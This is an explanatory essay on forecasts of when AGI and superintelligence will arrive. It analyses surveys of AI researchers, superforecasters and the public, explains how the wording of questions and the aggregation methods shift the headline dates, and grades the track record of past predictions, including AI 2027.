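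Election forecasts can only get so accurate, but AI could still far exceed human ability in other areas. A system far ahead of everyone in science, engineering and strategy would count as superintelligent on most definitions, even if it only matched the best election forecasters. The need to learn from experience is a better reason to expect later dates. If AI has to learn most skills at the speed of the real world, automating AI research in 2027 would produce a superb AI researcher, but the other abilities needed for superintelligence would take much longer.

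Kokotajlo's forecast holds only if a good enough AI researcher can design systems that learn from far less experience, or can replace most of that experience with simulation. Mathematics can't test this, because mathematicians don't need laboratories. A field such as experimental biology would be a better test, because each result can take weeks and a poorly chosen experiment wastes that time.

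## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Most AI researchers never publish a forecast, so the well-known dates come from a small and unusual group. Surveys ask other researchers for their forecasts. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times. The group writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published in leading AI venues. It covered two venues in 2016 and 2022 and has covered six since.

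Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Its main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents consider feasibility rather than adoption, and assume that science continues without major disruption. Other respondents, chosen at random, estimate the date of "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

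| Survey taken | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the numbers of respondents, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) gives the latest dates. The respondents answered in December 2024, three months before METR first reported a time horizon of about an hour, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. The 2042 forecast is therefore older than its publication date suggests.

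The expected date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Still, researchers seem to have changed their minds mainly about more distant developments, which they can say least about.

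High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differs from superintelligence, and either could come first. A superintelligence that was expensive to run and had no robots would not count as HLMI, because people would still do some tasks more cheaply. Machines that beat human workers by a small margin at every task would count as HLMI but not as superintelligence.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent to the 2016 survey gave a 20% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. Only 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more likely right than wrong. Those answers are ten years old, but they show that many researchers who expected HLMI did not expect a rapid takeoff to follow.

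### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

In the December 2024 survey, respondents forecast that full automation of labour would come 56 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though it should come no later than HLMI because occupations consist of tasks.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions get such different answers, but they suggest several reasons. One is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed, so people answering the question about full automation may have allowed for wars and other disasters. The 2023 answers make this unlikely to be the main reason. Among people asked for probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, while the median chance of full automation within 50 years was 10%. For disruption alone to explain the difference, respondents would have to think science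 had at most a 20% chance of avoiding it.

Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" and of mental work when they read "tasks". But when asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named computer and mathematical work, followed by science, and few of the leading suggestions were manual jobs. Some respondents may have ignored the instructions and forecast when employers would actually replace their workers, which would take longer.

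The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then tried to think of the occupation that would be hardest to automate. A single such occupation is enough to delay full automation. HLMI would be delayed in the same way by a single hard task, but the HLMI question doesn't prompt respondents to think of one. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about the full automation of occupations without the examples.

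### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asks the question in two forms. Half of its respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, respondents who gave years reached a 50% chance in about 2040, while those who gave probabilities reached it in about 2057. The published date of 2047 weights the two groups equally.

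The effect appears throughout the survey. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) gives the example of retail sales. When asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do the job, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. When asked for the chance that machines could do it by 2043, only about half gave 50% or more.

Nobody knows which form of the question produces better forecasts. The numbers in a question may influence the answer, since someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may take these as the sensible range and spread their probabilities across it. Whatever the cause, the wording of the question affects researchers' dates for HLMI about as much as eight years of progress in AI. The two forms produced dates 17 years apart in 2023, and the combined date moved 19 years between 2016 and 2024.

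### How analysts turn answers into a headline

Each respondent gives three points, and AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them to get a probability for every year. It uses the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so can't always pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski replaced these curves with ones that match every answer exactly. The combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

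The method of combining answers strongly affects the final estimate. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few very late answers dominate the mean. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081. For full automation in the 2023 survey, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years.

AI Impacts instead averages the probabilities that people give to each year. Adamczewski takes the median probability. If three researchers give 2%, 10% and 90% for arrival by 2050, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%. Adamczewski also pools the answers about tasks and occupations, because he regards them as two versions of one question. His recalculation compares the results for 2023 (it puts full automation in 2110, where the published figure is 2116):

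| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance | Approximate chance before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 51% |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 19% |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 21% |

The last column is interpolated between the published points. A headline could therefore report either one in two or one in five from the same survey.

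Journalists and researchers mostly choose the date for tasks over the date for occupations. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts had already called its own headline biased for leaving out occupations.

Pooling the questions is reasonable, since nobody has shown that one wording is better. The case for the median is weaker, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that it is an improvement. A reader who can't tell which researchers are right should give each some weight, including those at the extremes, and the mean does this. Pooling both questions and keeping the mean gives about 35% before 2050.

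### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This standard is higher than matching capable humans but lower than superintelligence.

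The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The experts then assumed that it would arrive by then and gave a date, for which the median was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. It is easy to read these as even odds of AGI by 2050, but the dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. For the median expert,

chance by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

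The experts' other estimates convert the same way. Assuming arrival before 2100, they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, these become 20% and 60%, and the overall chance would pass 50% in about 2057.

Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Suppose that a panel has three members:

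| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

The product of the two medians is 40%, but the median panellist gives 30%. If the panellists had swapped their answers to the second question, so that A gave 10%, B gave 90% and C gave 50%, the overall median would be 48%. The institute could remove this uncertainty by multiplying each person's answers together before taking the median.

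The question also asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so panellists are forecasting one another's opinions as well as the technology. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* criticised the institute for reporting an earlier question of this form as if it gave the probability of an event. The institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match for AI in 2030, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance of happening.

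People already disagree about whether current systems qualify as AGI, so they will probably not agree that it has arrived until some time after it does. To count under this question, the system must also be on sale. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 of 25 researchers interviewed expected AI companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A company could therefore have AGI for some time before it counted. Both requirements make the panel's dates later than dates for AGI itself.

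Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, uses fixed tests instead of a vote to settle its long-running question on when the first general AI will arrive. One system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and reach set scores on exam questions and programming problems. Outsiders can check these results, but the model car makes the date depend on robotics. The question would stay open even if a superintelligence existed but could not physically assemble the car.

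The panel gave late dates for AGI partly because it expected slower progress in the near term. In April, the best AI had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours on METR's tasks. The median expert gave even odds that this horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so the experts' date implies a doubling every year and a half to two years, several times slower than METR's trend. METR had measured a horizon of just over three hours before the survey closed.

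The panel rated the impact AI might have by 2040, but didn't estimate when superintelligence would arrive. The top level on its scale was an impact comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave that level a probability of 11% and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. The chance that superintelligence exists by 2040 could be higher, because one built in 2039 might not have had time to produce such an impact.

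### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's employees and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The surveys took place in August and covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. When the polling company put the question to 7,613 adults in September, the public figure was 44%.

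A Nobel-level discovery doesn't require superintelligence, or even AGI, so the staff's views on AI research are more useful for estimating when superintelligence will arrive. ITHome's *Anthropic 内部调查：大多数员工相信到 2030 年 AI 能完成至少八成工作* reports their median estimate that AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. If people did the other 5% at their present speed, development could go at most 20 times as fast as it does now. This forecast is less aggressive than the AI Futures Project's, in which AI takes over all of a leading company's research in 2027.

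Anthropic employees and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten employees expected AI to be able to do so by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public said AI would never be able to do it, while no more than 2% of employees said so.

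TecnoAndroid reasonably argues that if access to better models explained the gap, staff should also have rated today's AI more highly. But employees who have watched several unreleased models replace one another know more about the speed of progress, even if they rate today's AI the same as the public does.

Experience with AI explains at most part of the difference. The surveys listed eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who had never used AI, 28% expected it to be able to do at least seven of them by 2030, compared with 56% of those who regularly used it at work and 96% of Anthropic's staff. People who expect a lot from AI are more likely to use it and to work for Anthropic, so these figures don't show that using AI changes people's minds. Anthropic's employees also gain financially if investors share their expectations.

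### Who is missing

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to its latest survey and received 2,052 responses, so about 90% didn't reply. It excluded some responses from people it had invited by mistake. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts pays respondents to try to avoid hearing only from people with strong views, and for the same reason its 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. That year, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left because they disliked the questions.

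Some groups are still underrepresented. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who responded expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because the companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. If they think like Anthropic's employees, having too few of them also makes the survey's dates later. Researchers who worry about AI risk may be more likely to take part, but only about 10% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

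A survey of Anthropic employees underrepresents people who think AI progress is about to stall, since they have little reason to join the company. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters have no AI career or company shares to protect, but they earned their reputations mostly on geopolitical and economic questions, which resolve much sooner than a question about 2050.

Only one recent poll covers superintelligence separately. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 20.6% expected superintelligence in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25. The rest did not necessarily expect it before 2050, since some may think it will never come. With so few respondents, a figure near 20% could easily be eight points too high or too low.

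### Where the disagreement comes from

Different definitions account for part of the disagreement. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already exists and 5.9% said the same of superintelligence, even though the poll defined superintelligence as a system well beyond the best human experts in many fields. Those respondents can hardly have the same thing in mind as researchers who expect it to take decades.

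But people disagree widely even when they answer the same question in the same form. In 2023, AI Impacts asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 years to 50. That sevenfold range is much larger than the twofold difference between asking for years and asking for probabilities, so unclear questions can't fully explain the disagreement. Many researchers don't realise how far apart they are. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

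Forecasters who disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive don't seem to have very different evidence about the near future. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted that year's results about as well as people who expected it later. The 25 researchers in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mostly agreed that AI would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but their predictions diverged at the point where AI could develop AI by itself.

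This pattern is expected if researchers can see how fast AI is improving but nobody knows how much improvement superintelligence requires. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental discovery and 19.4% thought current methods were enough. Another year of steady progress would be consistent with both views.

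## How past forecasts have fared

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but by 1985 they could do very little of it. Also in 1965, I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 is still four years away.

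People tend to remember the boldest forecasts, and hardly anyone quotes the poll of computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie conducted in the early 1970s. Most of the respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a more systematic collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median answer if the source was a survey, so Michie's whole poll counts as one prediction.

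Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast put AI 16 to 25 years away, and it made up 34% of the predictions labelled "expert" and 39% of the rest. A cynical explanation is that researchers choose a date near enough to make their work sound important but far enough away that they will have retired before it can embarrass them. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

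Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also concluded that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, a mistaken finding that many people repeated. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. The 2012 paper had apparently used a column for how the person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" meant relying on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

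Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Each group is small, but the groups clearly differ. People who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because few people would devote a career to something they expect to be a hundred years away.

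Armstrong and Sotala were also struck that 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same time spans as the others. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it expected AI in less than 42 years, so the failed group could not include the most cautious forecasts. Repeatedly predicting that AI is twenty years away will also eventually produce a good forecast. Such a prediction made in 2010 gave a date of 2030, which is now close to many forecasters' medians.

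AI Impacts concludes more cautiously that many individual forecasts must be badly wrong, since dates that differ by a century can't all be right, but that the forecasts as a group could still be informative. Old and new predictions looked a fairly similar number of years ahead, which is weak evidence that forecasters were not responding much to what happened in the field.

Forecasts of AGI are likely to be poor no matter who makes them, because experts become accurate when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody has had that feedback about when AGI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala add that people predict steady work fairly well but are bad at predicting insights. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, whose age suggested to them that a proof was probably not close. Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later, in November 2026.

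### Too slow in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts about particular abilities get feedback much sooner. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after ChatGPT came out, a review of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Since then, most groups of forecasters have expected too little:

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
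| AI solves a major open mathematical problem in about 2054 | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | September 2026 |
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Benjamin Todd, August 2025 or soon after | 94% by September 2026 |
| 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by 2030 | Median expert, late 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
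| An 80% time horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026 | Most panellists | April 2026 |
| $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The others come from Todd, who in October scored forecasts by several groups and himself. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it.

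Some rows are less impressive than others. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the hard part of the programming test had only 15 problems. Earlier models had solved one each, and three in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, and those two extra problems were enough to make a forecast for 2030 come true.

The mathematical forecast was the worst miss. It was about 28 years too late, even though the question was asked less than two years before the event. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. He had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the event, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

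Todd attributes his other misses to more ordinary causes. He was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the old one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. When ability grows by a steady percentage, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% later doubles from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, but he had intuitively expected a rise from 10% to about 12%.

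### A group that was nearly right

One group did much better. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Most had heard about the survey through the AI Digest newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Some also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
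|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
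| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasters' ranges for the five technical tests were about as wide as they should have been. They were worse at predicting effects on the world. They expected half as much revenue as the companies earned and about three times as much public concern as there was.

People with short and long timelines did about equally well. On a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, those who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the technical tests, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

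Nine in ten of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2040, so "later" mostly meant the 2030s, and the result doesn't rule out a link between timelines and accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists, whose medians for AGI this spring fell around 2050, better represent people with long timelines, and they made much larger errors. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of their forecasts, but AI had passed that score by the end of 2025, as the median reader of AI Digest had expected.

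### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

The heads of AI companies have mostly made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. Todd estimates that they were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. It tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which five have been settled and four of those were wrong. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code in 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The fourth was the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, which was his reason for advising people to stop training them. The number of radiologists in the United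 States rose 17% between 2014 and 2023.

The site uses AI models to check its verdicts, and it picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Its verdicts also treat very different errors alike. Amodei's forecast looks about a year too early, since AI now writes most of the production code at Google, while Musk's was about superintelligence, which still doesn't exist. The site's one successful forecast, of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, came from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky won despite having put the chance at only about 16%, compared with Christiano's 8%.

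The State of AI Report is a less selective record. It makes about ten predictions for each coming year and grades them afterwards. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Even informed people's year-ahead predictions therefore fail quite often, but without stated probabilities we can't tell whether these failed more often than the forecasters expected.

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it gave numbers for each stage. In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

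In the scenario, the acceleration from fully automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and takes a year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, which would put superintelligence between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

These percentages depend on which predictions the forecasters include. In February, averaging all the predictions gave 75%, because nearly half were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. For the August estimate, the group dropped its older benchmark predictions, including the badly wrong one for SWE-bench. The group also recorded failed predictions that the percentages don't reflect. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and security at the leading companies was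 worse than in the story.

In August the group said its biggest error was its forecast of how prominent AI would be with the public, but AI's speed-up of AI research was also well behind schedule. Three months later, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put that speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the shift may be real, but much of it must come from better measurement, and METR's figure is very uncertain. The speed-up is the part of *AI 2027* that matters most for superintelligence, and these problems also make it the hardest part to grade.

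Critics, too, have judged *AI 2027* before its outcome was known. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said he had moved his dates later, and Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, declared that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. But a change in one person's forecast did not settle the matter, and a year later Kokotajlo reversed that change. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which also forecast AGI by 2027, cannot be fully judged yet either. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), three of its eight main predictions are on track, four are undecided, and one, that openly available models would fade, was clearly wrong.

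### What success on benchmarks says about AGI

A forecaster can predict next year's AI test scores correctly and still misjudge the date of AGI by decades, because the date also depends on how much progress AGI still requires. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagreed less about how fast scores would rise than about how much the scores showed about progress toward AGI.

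Effects on the economy are closer to what AGI would bring, and cautious forecasters have predicted them well. Most people, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd finds that it hasn't had one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expected, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines expected. AI revenue, however, grew faster than almost everybody predicted.

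Small economic effects are only weak evidence against an early superintelligence. Companies take years to reorganise around a new tool, and AI could automate research inside a few companies before most employers noticed much. Most forecasters with short timelines did not predict mass unemployment by 2026, so its absence does not count heavily against them. It counts more against the view that today's models can already do most jobs.

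The mathematical results are better evidence of how far away AGI is. Researchers had expected a major proof to be thirty years away because they thought it needed abilities that AI was far from having. Either AI has gained those abilities or the proof didn't need them, as happened with chess. If AI has gained them, AGI is closer than researchers thought, but otherwise the researchers have learned mostly about mathematics rather than about how close AGI is.

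### Earlier dates or wider ranges

A forecaster whose errors fall on both sides should widen the range, but one whose errors keep falling on the same side has a bias and should move the whole forecast. The five forecasts in the table of underestimates all erred on the same side. If they were independent, and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, this would happen by chance about once in 16 times. But they are not independent, because the same models produced nearly all the results, so the five misses are closer to one piece of evidence for bias than to five.

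The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2025 that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older tests. AI Impacts' date for HLMI has moved earlier in every survey since 2016. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thinks, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that METR's study led many people to make changes they should have made months before.

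So the record does justify earlier dates for the people who made these errors, including the typical superforecaster and the typical researcher in the surveys. How much earlier depends on what the tests measure. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster's median for AGI is 24 years away, and that progress on tests has been twice as fast as the forecaster assumed:

| What the faster progress applies to | New median |
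|---|---|
| Everything AGI needs | 2038 |
| Half of the work, with the other half still to follow at the old pace | 2044 |
| Only part of the work, while a slower part takes the full 24 years alongside it | 2050 |

In the last row, AI masters every task with a checkable answer, but its judgement takes longer to improve. A forecaster who can't rule this out should move the median date by less than the test scores alone would justify, and end up with a wider range of dates than before.

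People who already expected AGI by about 2030 have no such reason to move their dates. AI Digest readers' forecasts of results on technical tests were about right, and *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project moved its dates back in 2025 and forward in 2026, so its past errors don't show whether its next error will be too early or too late.

The older failures still matter, mainly for estimating the chance that superintelligence arrives very late. Simon and Good knew as much about computers as anyone alive, and they were wrong by decades because they underestimated how much was missing. Today's forecasters have far more data about the speed of progress than Simon had, but they have no direct measurement of how much more progress is needed. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined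 five well-known cases, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, and found that experts were generally overconfident. The researchers who expected a major proof in 2054 were also overconfident, but their date turned out to be too late.
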